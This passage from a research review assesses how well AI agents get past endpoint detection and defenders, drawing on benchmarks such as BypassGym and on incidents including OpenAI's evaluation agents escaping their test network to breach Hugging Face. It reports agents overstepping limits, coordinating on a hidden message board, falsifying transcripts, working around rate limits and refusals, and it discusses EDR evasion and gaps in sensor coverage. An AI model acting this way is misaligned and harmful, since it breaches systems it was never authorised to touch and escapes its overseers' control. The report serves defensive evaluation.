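| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 of 30 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
| Enterprise range | 11 of 13 machines | 6 or 11 of 13, depending on the defending model |
| Military range | 16 machines (15 planned) | 0 with either defending model |

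The study has few runs, with a single result for each of the 16 defended set-ups on the smaller networks and one for each combination of defending model and larger range. Repeating a run could have given a different result.

The defenders also had advantages that a real team might lack. They had administrator access and a full description of the network, while the attacker had to explore it. On the two larger ranges, they started 30 minutes before the attacker. They used open-source tools for collecting logs and managing endpoints, not a commercial EDR product.

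Some of the zeros came from defenses that would stop a real company from doing business. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked so much traffic that every server became unreachable. The scoring counted only captured flags, so it did not penalize the defenders for this.

On the military range, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take control without defenders, whereas the defended runs ended after about seven and five hours. In the first undefended session, which lasted about four hours, the attacker captured only three machines. Comparing those three with the zero captured in the defended runs is therefore fairer than comparing the undefended total of 16 with zero, although the researchers ended the defended runs because the attacker had stopped making progress.

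In one of the two defended military runs, strong passwords and other protections already in place kept the attacker out. The defender contributed little, because it never noticed the attacker and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones it was meant to protect. In the other run, the defender responded well, detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and containing it 16 minutes later.

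*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more defended runs on the same two ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked in the style of five known state-backed groups, and either the same model or a much smaller one defended, again with a 30-minute head start. The researchers counted all ten runs on the enterprise range as wins for the attacker, and all ten on the military range as successful defences or stalemates. The distinction is not entirely clear, because two captured machines counted as an attacker's win in one enterprise run but as a successful defence in one military run, where the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

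The speed of detection was a poor guide to who won on either range. On the enterprise range, the defender detected the attacker in seven of the ten runs, after between 8 minutes and about 2 hours. The fastest detection came in a run where the attacker went on to capture every machine. On the military range, some detections took as long as 90 minutes, yet the attacker captured nothing in those runs.

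Balassone and colleagues found that the layout of the network mattered most, because the military range separated its sections more strictly. The most useful thing a defender did was change the preset passwords on the security tools before the attack began. In the model, both reduce S and not h, because they make the attack harder to complete even if nobody is watching. The two studies therefore measure the effect of defence as a whole, not the effect of detection alone.

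### Is the noise a lasting weakness?

Agents in these tests were often noisy, doing things that defenders can easily notice. In the successful defence of the military range, for example, the defender's monitoring tools produced 4,157 alerts in about half an hour. If agents are noisy because they can't be quieter, high benchmark scores will overstate their chances against EDR for some time. If they are noisy only because most tests don't penalise it, real attackers may be able to make the same models much quieter.

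There is some evidence that poor stealth is a lasting weakness of AI attackers. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker was noisy even though it had been told to be stealthy and the defender could cut it off. General progress doesn't seem to fix the problem automatically either, since Irregular's evasion scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were almost the same, even though Astra was much better at other cyber tasks.

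Dawson and Wood examined eight reckless runs in which the agent had written down its reasoning. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should avoid destructive changes and got the flag safely, but then altered an existing project. In others, agents treated a limit on the number of requests as an obstacle to get around rather than a sign to stop. The researchers chose these runs because the reasoning was informative, so the runs can't show how common such behaviour is, but they suggest that an agent may know the careful option and still not take it.

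Other results suggest that how much noise an agent makes depends on the test. The same models often behaved carefully: Claude Opus 4.8 solved the project task stealthily in 6 of 10 runs. In some of the examples that Dawson and Wood compare, the careful route took no more work than the careless one. The test software may also have encouraged recklessness. It stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some of the applications required the agent to wait 60 seconds before trying again. The careful solution didn't need the wait, but an agent that had started with the wrong approach had little chance to wait as long as it should. Dawson and Wood suspect that training rewards agents for success without penalising the traces they leave, but they say they haven't tested this.

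The software around the model seems to matter as well. *ZERO-APT* (2026) compares four attack systems, including the authors' own, against the same simulated defender. Detection rates ranged from about 31% to 72%, and the systems detected less often succeeded more often, from 20% of cases for the most detected to 77% for the least. Agents therefore probably differ in how noisy they are. This doesn't prove that stealth caused the success, because a more capable system may also need fewer actions. Two systems had almost the same detection rate, but one succeeded 77% of the time and the other 63%, so something besides detection must have played a part.

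Asking an agent to be stealthy wasn't enough in the one study that tried it against active defenders, but the variation between runs and between systems suggests that noise isn't a fixed property of language models. Companies would be unwise to treat noise as a permanent safeguard, especially since attackers have more reason to reduce it than most benchmark designers have had.

A better test would run the same agent on the same defended range under three conditions: with no mention of stealth, with an instruction to be stealthy, and with a score that falls each time the agent raises an alert. If the agent became quieter and still reached its objective, the test design would mostly explain the earlier noise. If it stayed noisy, or stayed quiet only by giving up, that would suggest a lack of ability. Balassone and colleagues leave stealth-focused instructions to future work. *Autonomous Adversary*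 (2026), a study of agents that simulate attacks for defenders, does not establish how detectable its agents are, although their records contain several behaviours that EDR products commonly monitor. The test would also need a commercial endpoint product, as in the laboratory benchmark BypassGym, because a commercial sensor may detect an agent that a simulated defender misses.

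## Laboratory tests against commercial endpoint products

*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can get remote-control software to run on Windows machines with a commercial endpoint product installed. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs (79%). Most earlier studies of AI-written malware submitted it to scanning services or offline detectors, which can't show whether it would work on a protected machine. BypassGym runs the software on real Windows systems, so it gives much better evidence about endpoint products. However, it covers only one stage of an attack, and an agent can pass even if the product raises an alert.

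### How BypassGym works

Each run pairs one endpoint product with one payload, which here means ready-made code that lets an attacker control a machine remotely. The payload can't start on its own, so the agent has to build a Windows program that starts it. Yuan and colleagues gave each agent the payload, the software for building the program, and public expert material on getting past endpoint defences, including reusable code.

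The agent first tries its program on a machine with no security product, where it can make up to ten repairs per round. Once the program works there, the test system runs it on a second machine with the product installed and returns a list of the checks it failed. The agent can then revise the program and try again, for up to ten rounds. The test system restores the second machine to a saved state before each attempt, so a failed program leaves nothing behind.

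The program passes only if it starts, connects to the researchers' server and is still running about 80 seconds later. The server must also be able to send it a command, receive the output, and copy a file in each direction. Alerts do not affect the result. BypassGym therefore measures success against EDR in the most basic of the four senses, that the program ran, but the extra checks also confirm that an attacker could have used it.

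The main experiment took place in September 2026. It covered five lightweight models, six products and three payloads, with one run for each of the 90 combinations.

### Results by product and model

Before testing the agents, the researchers submitted each payload as an unmodified standard program with default options. All three programs worked on the unprotected machine, but the products stopped this well-known attack software in all but 3 of the 18 combinations of payload and product. The agents' much higher success rate therefore came mainly from what they built around the payloads.

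Results varied more between products than between models. One product let through all 15 runs, another let through only 5, and the other four let through 11 to 14. The exact 95% intervals for the highest and lowest rates are 78–100% and 12–62%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with one run per combination. However, those two products ran on different editions of Windows, which may explain part of the gap.

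A product's results against the unmodified payloads poorly predicted its results against the agents. One product stopped all three unmodified payloads but let through all 15 agent runs. The product that stopped the most agent runs let one unmodified payload through. When the five agents were given that payload to get past the same product, four failed. One of the four had refused the task, but the other three may have made the payload easier to detect than the original.

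The payloads showed a similar reversal. All six products had stopped one payload in its standard form, yet agents got it to run in 27 of 30 attempts, compared with 24 and 20 of 30 for the other two. Yuan and colleagues caution that their design can't fully separate detection of the payload from detection of the program around it.

DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash passed 17 of its 18 runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GLM-5.3 Flash 15 each, GPT-6 Luna 14 and Qwen3.7 Plus 10. If two models were equally capable, a gap as large as 17 against 10 would occur in about 2% of comparisons (Fisher's exact test). A gap as large as 17 against 14 would occur in about 34%, so the order of the top four is uncertain.

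Some runs failed for reasons other than the security product. In three of Qwen's failed runs, the agent kept resubmitting the same files. Agents declined the task at some point in four runs, and three of those failed. In the fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash refused 35 times and then produced a program that passed, which shows how unreliable refusals are as a safeguard.

The test system may also have influenced the results. When one product detected a program, it sometimes traced the activity back to the researchers' test software and deleted that as well. Yuan and colleagues counted these cases as failures for the agent. In a real attack, a victim might start the program by opening a file, and a product might respond differently to that.

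### What the agents relied on

Yuan and colleagues ran further tests on DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash to find out how much the agents depended on outside help. The table gives the number of successes out of 18.

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All expert material, detailed feedback | 17 | 15 |
| Reusable code without the written explanations | 15 | 13 |
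| No expert material | 13 | 9 |
| All expert material, pass-or-fail feedback only | 14 | 14 |
| All expert material, first submission only | 14 | 14 |

Removing the expert material made the biggest difference. Across both models, successes fell from 32 in 36 runs to 22. If the material had no effect and the runs were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, although each model's drop alone could be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues conclude that neither model could consistently invent the missing methods on its own.

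The agents may still be dangerous without the researchers' help. They passed 61% of runs with no expert material, and they could search the web if their scaffold allowed it. The material was public, so a real attacker could collect it too. The researchers' contribution was to select and organise it, which an attacker would have to do only once.

The agents' instructions also recommended one general approach, and 50 of the 71 passing programs used it. If the vendors learned to stop it, many of these programs might fail at the same time, although the agents might then find another approach.

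Across all five models, 58 of the 90 runs (64%) passed the first time the agent submitted a program to the product, without any feedback from the protected machine. This may be a better figure for real attacks than 79%, because an attacker can't reset a company's machines after a failed attempt. The agents had already practised on an unprotected machine, but a real attacker could do the same in private.

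Agents did no better when told only that a program had failed than when allowed a single submission. Detailed feedback added one success for GLM-5.3 Flash and three for DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash. These differences are small, and revising a program could also break it. In 17 runs, the product stopped a working program, and the agent's next version no longer worked even on the unprotected machine.

The choice of scaffold hardly changed the success rate. GLM-5.3 Flash passed 15 runs with each of three scaffolds, and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash passed 16 or 17. Asking the models to reason for longer didn't reliably help. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash passed 17 runs at the lowest setting and 16 at the two higher ones, while GLM-5.3 Flash went from 11 to 14. Yuan and colleagues take the increase as a sign that GLM-5.3 Flash benefits from more reasoning, but with one run per combination, a difference of three could easily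 be due to chance.

### Passing programs one to four weeks later

An endpoint product that misses a program today may detect it next week, once its vendor has analysed more data. To test this, Yuan and colleagues reran all 71 passing programs one to four weeks later, after giving each product 24 hours to update. Of these, 62 (87%) still passed.

The nine failures came from three products. The survival rate was 100% for the other three products and 62% for the worst-affected one. In five of the nine cases, the program stopped or disappeared, which suggests that the product had started to detect it. In the other four, the program kept running but never contacted the researchers' server. The product may have blocked the connection, or there may have been an unrelated technical fault.

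The high survival rate shows that routine updates did not quickly close the gaps, but it probably overstates how long the same programs would last in a real campaign. The researchers ran them only on their own isolated machines, whereas an attacker would run them at many companies and give the vendors more chances to notice them. Yuan and colleagues reported their findings to the vendors but do not say whether they did so before the repeat tests. The 87% applies only to those few weeks, since any update can change a product's behaviour.

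### What a pass leaves out

The 71 passes may include programs that no product noticed and programs that immediately raised a serious alert. Yuan and colleagues left alerts out of the success test because the products have no common public interface that gives complete alert records. This is reasonable for comparing products automatically, but the test doesn't measure how often an agent went unnoticed. The setup also had no SOC to act on an alert.

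BypassGym's observation period was also short. An attacker who has just got a program to run usually still has most of the attack ahead. On AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, a typical run took many hours. A product that stopped the program after five minutes would have ended such an attack, but BypassGym would have recorded a pass. The later repeat tests used the same short period, so they have the same problem.

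BypassGym also doesn't require the agent to move through a network. The test system placed the program on the machine and started it, so the agent didn't have to break in or persuade anyone to open a file. The program then ran a harmless command and copied a test file. A real intruder would need many more steps, each with its own risk of detection.

The choice of products also limits the conclusions. Yuan and colleagues tested products from Microsoft, Kaspersky, Elastic, Trend Micro, Sophos and Bitdefender and call all six "EDR". But the Microsoft product was Windows Defender Antivirus, which lacks the detection and response features of Microsoft Defender XDR, the product Prinos and Brush used. Yuan and colleagues list each product's version but not its settings, so it is unclear how much detection and response was active in the other five. They did not test products from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne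 or Palo Alto Networks, all leading EDR vendors, so a company that relies on one of those products can't infer its own risk from these results.

Yuan and colleagues argue that their success rates are lower bounds on what agents can do, because the expert material covered only some of the known methods. The models were also lightweight, and stronger ones might do better. This argument is convincing for getting a program to run on these products, at least for an attacker who can keep trying. It does not extend to whole attacks, which require other steps as well.

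They also argue that a real attacker may not care whether a product raises an alert, as long as commands run and files can be copied. This is plausible if the attacker can finish within minutes or if nobody is watching. Otherwise, an alert can reveal the attack. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes an attacker who was using AI to test ways past EDR, and whose activity was discovered because the test machine raised alerts.

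### Endpoint defences inside longer attacks

Two studies from earlier in 2026 tested agents on multi-step attacks that included endpoint defences. Neither names the products or reports how the agents would have done without the defences, so their results are better evidence about the difficulty of long attacks than about EDR.

*AgentCyberRange* has eight ranges, each a simulated company network, with 156 machines in total. Only 43 are on the intended attack paths, and the rest are decoys or supporting services. Four ranges require the agent to get past defences. Some of these run software that blocks common payloads and suspicious programs, and some have decoy services to attract intruders. In selected ranges, an AI agent plays a defender who reacts to signs such as repeated failed logins. One range has a monitoring program that quarantines files, watches processes and network connections,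 and stops activity it classifies as malicious. The program resembles EDR, but the researchers do not identify it as a commercial product.

An agent scores by leaving a marker file on each machine it takes over, in a restricted folder if the task calls for administrator rights. The evaluation software checks for these files at intervals. Once it finds one, the machine counts as taken even if the defences later remove the agent. Alerts do not lower the agent's score.

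The researchers gave six AI systems three attempts at each range, with a limit of 500 steps and two hours per attempt. GPT-5.5 did best, taking 31.7% of the targets on average, while the other five took between 5.7% and 15.0%. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 about the network layout and specific weaknesses, its average rose to 46.3%.

The researchers identify the agents' own poor choices, rather than defenses, as the main obstacles. Agents wasted many steps on machines with no exploitable weakness and failed to use the access they had already gained. In one case, agents took over a company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords that would have opened the next system. Simple blocking was often ineffective because, after antivirus software deleted an agent's file, the agent could produce a changed version and quickly regain access.

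The agents were also noisy, repeatedly setting off decoys and leaving warnings in the logs. Their instructions may have encouraged this, because they included a direction to "iterate aggressively" and a note that taking over more machines usually scored better than gaining deeper control of one.

*Autonomous Adversary*, a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, tested agents on a Windows company network with unnamed endpoint protection. In each of two scenarios, the agent started on one machine and had to reach a protected file on another. In one condition, the agents followed a human expert's plan. In the others, they either divided the objective into tasks themselves or worked without outside guidance.

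The expert's nine-step plan for the first scenario begins by switching off the antivirus software and monitoring on the target machine, and ends by switching the monitoring back on. Completing all nine steps therefore shows that an agent can carry out an attack after somebody with sufficient rights has disabled the defences, which is much easier than attacking while they are running. The ten-step plan for the second scenario does not include switching off the defences, but the researchers do not report whether the defences stopped anything there.

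A language model judged each task by checking the record for specific evidence, such as the contents of the protected file. It was the same model as the one carrying out the attack. Human researchers checked its verdicts only for the runs with an expert plan. The results for the first scenario are as follows:

| Model | Expert's plan | Agent's own plan | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 tasks | 10 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
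| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 13 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 1 of 9 | 2 of 10 | no result |

These figures come from the best of several runs in each condition, so they don't show how the agents usually performed. In the last two columns, the agents chose their own tasks, and finishing more of them didn't necessarily mean getting closer to the protected file. In its best run with its own plan, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to obtain the administrator's credentials but read the file by another route. In the harder second scenario, no model completed more than 6 of the 10 tasks in the expert's plan.

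Agents mostly failed because of badly formed commands, unstable tools and trouble with credentials. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes looking for passwords and found none. It then carried on as if it had found some, and tried an old password that didn't work on the new machine. The researchers attribute none of these failures to a security product catching the agent. The study is therefore good evidence that agents of that generation were unreliable at long attacks, but almost no evidence about endpoint protection.

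### Does a model's general rank predict its rank here?

The three studies do not contain enough data to tell whether general benchmark scores predict success against endpoint products. If they did, a company could estimate its risk from a new model as soon as the model's scores came out.

Only two of the five models tested in BypassGym have comparable scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models by their average performance on a range of tests, gives GLM-5.3 Flash 42 points on its general index. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Max)とGLM-5.3 (Max)* gives DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash 39, apparently on the same version of the index. DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash did better in BypassGym, with 17 successes to GLM-5.3 Flash's 15. But if the two models were equally good at the task, a gap of at least two would occur in about 60% of comparisons, so this is hardly evidence against a link between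 index scores and success in BypassGym.

The AgentCyberRange results fit a link somewhat better. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), a third-party copy of the same company's index from June, covers four of the six models. It ranks them in the same order as their average scores over three attempts:

| Model | General index | Average over three attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
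| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.3 | 15.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 56.6 | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 12.2% | 9.8% |

Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so a perfect match would happen by chance about 4% of the time. However, the averages of the last three models are less than three percentage points apart, and the order changes if we use the single-attempt scores. The researchers also left out 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. Even if the match is real, it may show only that generally stronger models are better at attacking networks, not that they are better at getting past endpoint protection, because the scores combine ranges with and without defences.

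In *Autonomous Adversary*, the ranking of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 depended on the guidance the agents had, so there was no stable ranking for benchmark scores to predict. Opus did much better than Sonnet when the agents made their own plans and much worse when they had no guidance, and the two tied when they followed an expert's plan.

Of the three studies, only BypassGym isolates success against commercial products, but its five models are too similar to show whether benchmark scores predict that success. All five are lightweight, and four of them each passed between 14 and 17 of 18 runs. The strictest product would probably separate models better, since only 5 of 15 runs against it passed, but each model had only three of those runs.

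## What happens on working networks

On a working network, an agent faces real monitoring, many kinds of machine and people who may respond. The evidence comes from tests that the network's owner allowed and from real intrusions. In most of these cases, agents gained more access than an ordinary user should have, and monitoring detected at least some of what they did. But none of the cases shows how an agent fares against a known EDR product when defenders respond to the product's alerts as they normally would.

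### Tests on government systems

In AISI's exercise on the staging copy of its research platform, only the more advanced monitoring system flagged any of the autonomous agents' activity. That system combined a sensor on the machines with scans of the surrounding cloud environment, and AISI does not say which of the two detected the agents. Among other things, the system flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment. Such traffic may stand out less on the live platform, where researchers work all day.

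AISI also doesn't say whether any flagged actions were part of the five-step path that led to other users' data. If they were, a response team might have stopped the attack partway. If the flags came only from failed attempts elsewhere, an agent that made fewer mistakes might have completed the path unnoticed. AISI describes no attempt to stop the agents, so the exercise measured alerts but not response.

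AISI used the models in three ways, which would look very different to a defender. In the first, a coding agent read the platform's source code, which leaves a sensor nothing to record because the agent touches no running machine. In the second, an autonomous agent probed the staging environment. In the third, a security researcher steered the model and approved each action before it ran. The five-step path was found both by the autonomous agents and in the researcher-led sessions, and one model found it for under £150 in tokens. AISI gives no separate detection result for the researcher-led sessions, so the exercise can't show whether human control makes an attack harder to detect.

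In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and a government department, published a related study, *When AI Leaves the Lab*. Teams from nine public organisations spent a month using AI models to search the government's public source code for vulnerabilities. They reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding. Some findings were critical, and other safeguards already covered some of the rest.

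The teams searched code and didn't attack running systems, so the results suggest that AI makes it easier to find ways in but provide no evidence about whether an intruder would be detected. One flaw would have let an outsider run commands on a machine that carries out automated jobs for an important government service. The attacker would then have had to act on that machine, where monitoring might have detected them. The centre cautions that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

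### ARTEMIS on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents, including their own system ARTEMIS, on the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, and the participants searched them for vulnerabilities with the access of an ordinary student. The professionals had up to ten hours each, and the researchers scored the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's 16-hour runs. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

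ARTEMIS ran in two versions. One combined models from several companies and came second with 95.2 points, behind a human with 111.4. Of its 11 findings, 9 were valid. The other version used only GPT-5 and came seventh with 53.2 points, with 6 of its 11 findings valid. The GPT-5 version cost $18 an hour, which is the figure cited in the study's summary. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional.

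The study also allows a rare comparison between a benchmark and a live network. Three combinations of scaffold and model have a score on both the university network and Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks:

| Scaffold and model | Cybench | Points on the live network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |

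With the same model, ARTEMIS and the simpler CyAgent did almost equally well on Cybench, but ARTEMIS earned nearly three times as many points on the live network. One likely reason is that CyAgent ended its own run in just under two hours, whereas ARTEMIS could summarise its progress and start a new session. A short puzzle doesn't test this ability. On the live network, CyAgent did slightly better with Claude Sonnet 4 than with GPT-5, the reverse of their order on Cybench. Each had only one live run, so the reversal could easily be chance.

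The points do not measure success against defenders, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have stopped. Lin and colleagues list this as a limitation because it removed the defensive conditions of a real attack. Counting the approvals separately for the agents and the professionals would show which group the staff would have stopped first. Future tests on live networks could collect these counts with little extra work, since the staff have to make each decision anyway.

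### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Real attackers don't get their flagged actions approved. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers, whom Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and considers a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its coding tool Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), some of the intrusions succeeded.

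The first known signal of the attack came from Anthropic, which supplied the model. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations. The victims' own security products may still have raised alerts, or even blocked some of the activity, without the victims knowing that it was part of a larger campaign or that an AI system was involved.

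According to the law firm Paul Weiss's summary, Anthropic found that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently. This figure measures Claude's share of the work, not how often it succeeded. The attackers' 10 to 20% may have included the most important decisions.

The campaign doesn't yield a success rate against EDR either. To calculate one, we would need to know which of the 30 organisations ran EDR and why the failed attempts failed. An attempt can fail because the agent never finds a way in, before endpoint protection plays any part. The September date also doesn't show how long the attackers stayed on any network, because it marks when Anthropic noticed the campaign rather than when they got in.

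### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is much better documented. OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when agents escaped their test network and broke into Hugging Face to find a way to pass it. OpenAI had not intended the attack, and no human directed it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

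The agents got in through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. OpenAI found that they ran code on 41 of these servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that software manages together. According to Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including preparations on other companies' systems.

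According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face used a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security telemetry, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The disclosure doesn't name an EDR product. OpenAI's statement (2026) lists the EDR vendor CrowdStrike among the company's outside advisers, but this doesn't show that either OpenAI or Hugging Face had CrowdStrike's sensor on the affected machines.

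The response may have been slower than the detection. The agents entered on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July. The company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that weekend alerts had not always reached someone so quickly. Hugging Face doesn't give the time of the first signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came before the alert and how much after.

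The agents acted so quickly that any delay in responding mattered. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions that Hugging Face recovered for each day, which peaked at 7,677 on 11 July, or about 320 an hour. At that rate, if a responder took only 15 minutes to act on an alert, the agents could take about 80 more actions in that time.

Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the campaign failed. Each failure could have left evidence, but thousands of them didn't prompt a response in time to prevent data theft. Hugging Face concluded that agents make ordinary weaknesses more damaging for defenders because they can replace a failed approach so quickly, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*.

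The length of the agents' stay is still a poor measure of how well the defenders did. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the attack then wound down. Wijk and colleagues could not determine why those runs ended, so the cause may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face. If a human attacker had kept restarting the agents, the defenders' response on Monday might have come in the middle of a much larger attack.

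Hugging Face also used AI agents to investigate the attack. They reconstructed it from the logs in hours, which the company says would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Defenders who have such a model ready may be able to respond faster, so the outcome of an AI-led attack also depends on the defenders' AI.

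### OpenAI's alerts

OpenAI's monitoring noticed trouble on its own network before the attack on Hugging Face began. The table shows three alerts that OpenAI describes.

| Date | What raised the alert | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A scan of many network ports in the research environment | Traced the scan to an ExploitGym run, and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Problems after agents overloaded an internal software service | Found that agents had taken over the service, took it offline and revoked their credentials |
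| 19 July | Unusual calls to the system that manages identities | Stopped the evaluation, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Detection was fairly fast, with an alert on 27 June, one day after agents first took over the service, but OpenAI took another eight days to remove them. The responders had a harmless explanation for the scan, because hacking activity is expected during a hacking test. They also found that the agents were using the service as a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board on 5 and 6 July. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents found another way out a day later.

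Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on warning signs. In the case of the 27 June alert, OpenAI mainly failed to act. An evaluation that counted any alert as a success for the defender would have counted this one, even though the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

The last alert came six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. The companies then realised they might be investigating the same attack.

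### What the attack implies for benchmark scores

Most benchmark scores come from one agent working on one task. At Hugging Face, agents shared credentials and working methods, so one agent could build on what another had done. For example, one agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced another agent's exploit and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but failed to get broader access to the cluster. The main chain of attacks came from an internal OpenAI model of comparable size, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

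This may mean that persistence and cooperation matter more on a real network than a typical benchmark score suggests. The evidence is weak, though, because the two models' agents did not attack under controlled conditions. To separate the effects of cooperation and model, OpenAI would have to run equal numbers of agents from each model against the same network, with and without a shared message board.

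Elastic, which sells endpoint protection, compared the published account of the attack with its own detection rules and says the rules already cover the types of behaviour involved. This is plausible, since the agents' methods were largely familiar. But Elastic made the comparison after the attack, when it knew what to look for. Customers may also not have switched the relevant rules on, and staff may not see an alert until days later. A better test would replay the recorded actions on a copy of the affected systems, with the product set up as a typical customer had it before the attack.

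### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports are a biased sample of attacks, and they can make EDR look either worse or better than it is. Suppose AI agents attack 100 companies that run EDR. The product stops 60 of the attacks early, and the companies treat them as routine alerts and publish nothing. Another 30 attacks succeed, and the victims later discover and report them. The last ten also succeed, but nobody notices. The true success rate is 40%, but it is 100% in the published reports, which makes EDR look useless. The reports also make detection look perfect, because they include only attacks that defenders eventually discovered.

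A victim that discovers an attack may not know which model carried it out, and without knowing that, nobody can compare the model's benchmark scores with what it did. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it could tell that the attacker was an autonomous system but not which model was behind it, and it found out only because OpenAI came forward. Anthropic could connect GTG-1002 with Claude because the attackers used its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have noticed.

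The records can also be incomplete or false. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's count covers only the actions it could recover, mostly from logs on an outside system the agents had used. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although only on a small scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't check OpenAI's account of its own response, which was outside the scope of their investigation, so the dates and decisions in the table of alerts come mainly from OpenAI's unverified account.

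The type of network also limits the conclusions. The Hugging Face attack took place on cloud servers, and AISI's exercise on a cloud platform. The university network consisted mostly of Unix-based machines and small connected devices, with few Windows computers. A sensor on an employee's Windows laptop monitors different programs and a different pattern of normal work, so a detection rate from a cloud server may not apply there. BypassGym tested Windows machines, but not an attack across a network.

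### Attacks that avoid the sensor

Attackers don't have to defeat EDR if they attack only machines that don't run it. The university in Lin and colleagues' study required advanced EDR only on systems it rated as moderate or high risk. Some devices can't run a normal EDR sensor. Both versions of ARTEMIS found default passwords on server management controllers, small built-in computers that let staff operate a server remotely. These controllers work separately from the server's main operating system, where an EDR sensor runs.

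The effect of gaps in sensor coverage depends on how they are distributed. Suppose 10% of a company's machines have no sensor. If the gaps were scattered at random, an attack that passed through five machines would avoid every sensor only once in 100,000 attempts (0.1^5). But gaps are likely to cluster, because companies often choose which machines to cover by type or level of risk. If a whole section of the network has no sensors, an attacker whose starting point and objective are both in that section avoids every sensor.

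Partial coverage can greatly raise an attack's chance of success, even when the attacker can't avoid every sensor. A 32-step attack that would succeed 60% of the time on an undefended network succeeds only about 12% of the time if defenders have a 5% chance of ending it at each step. If only eight of the steps take place on monitored machines, and the other steps are not monitored at all, it succeeds about 40% of the time, even though the agent is no better at avoiding detection.

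An attacker with valid credentials can look like an employee doing ordinary work, even on a monitored machine. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. After the break-in, the agents collected many more, including keys to the company's private network and code repositories. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that once the agents could run code, they relied mainly on exposed credentials. With a stolen key, an agent can read data through the normal service and may never need to run a suspicious program on the machine that stores it.

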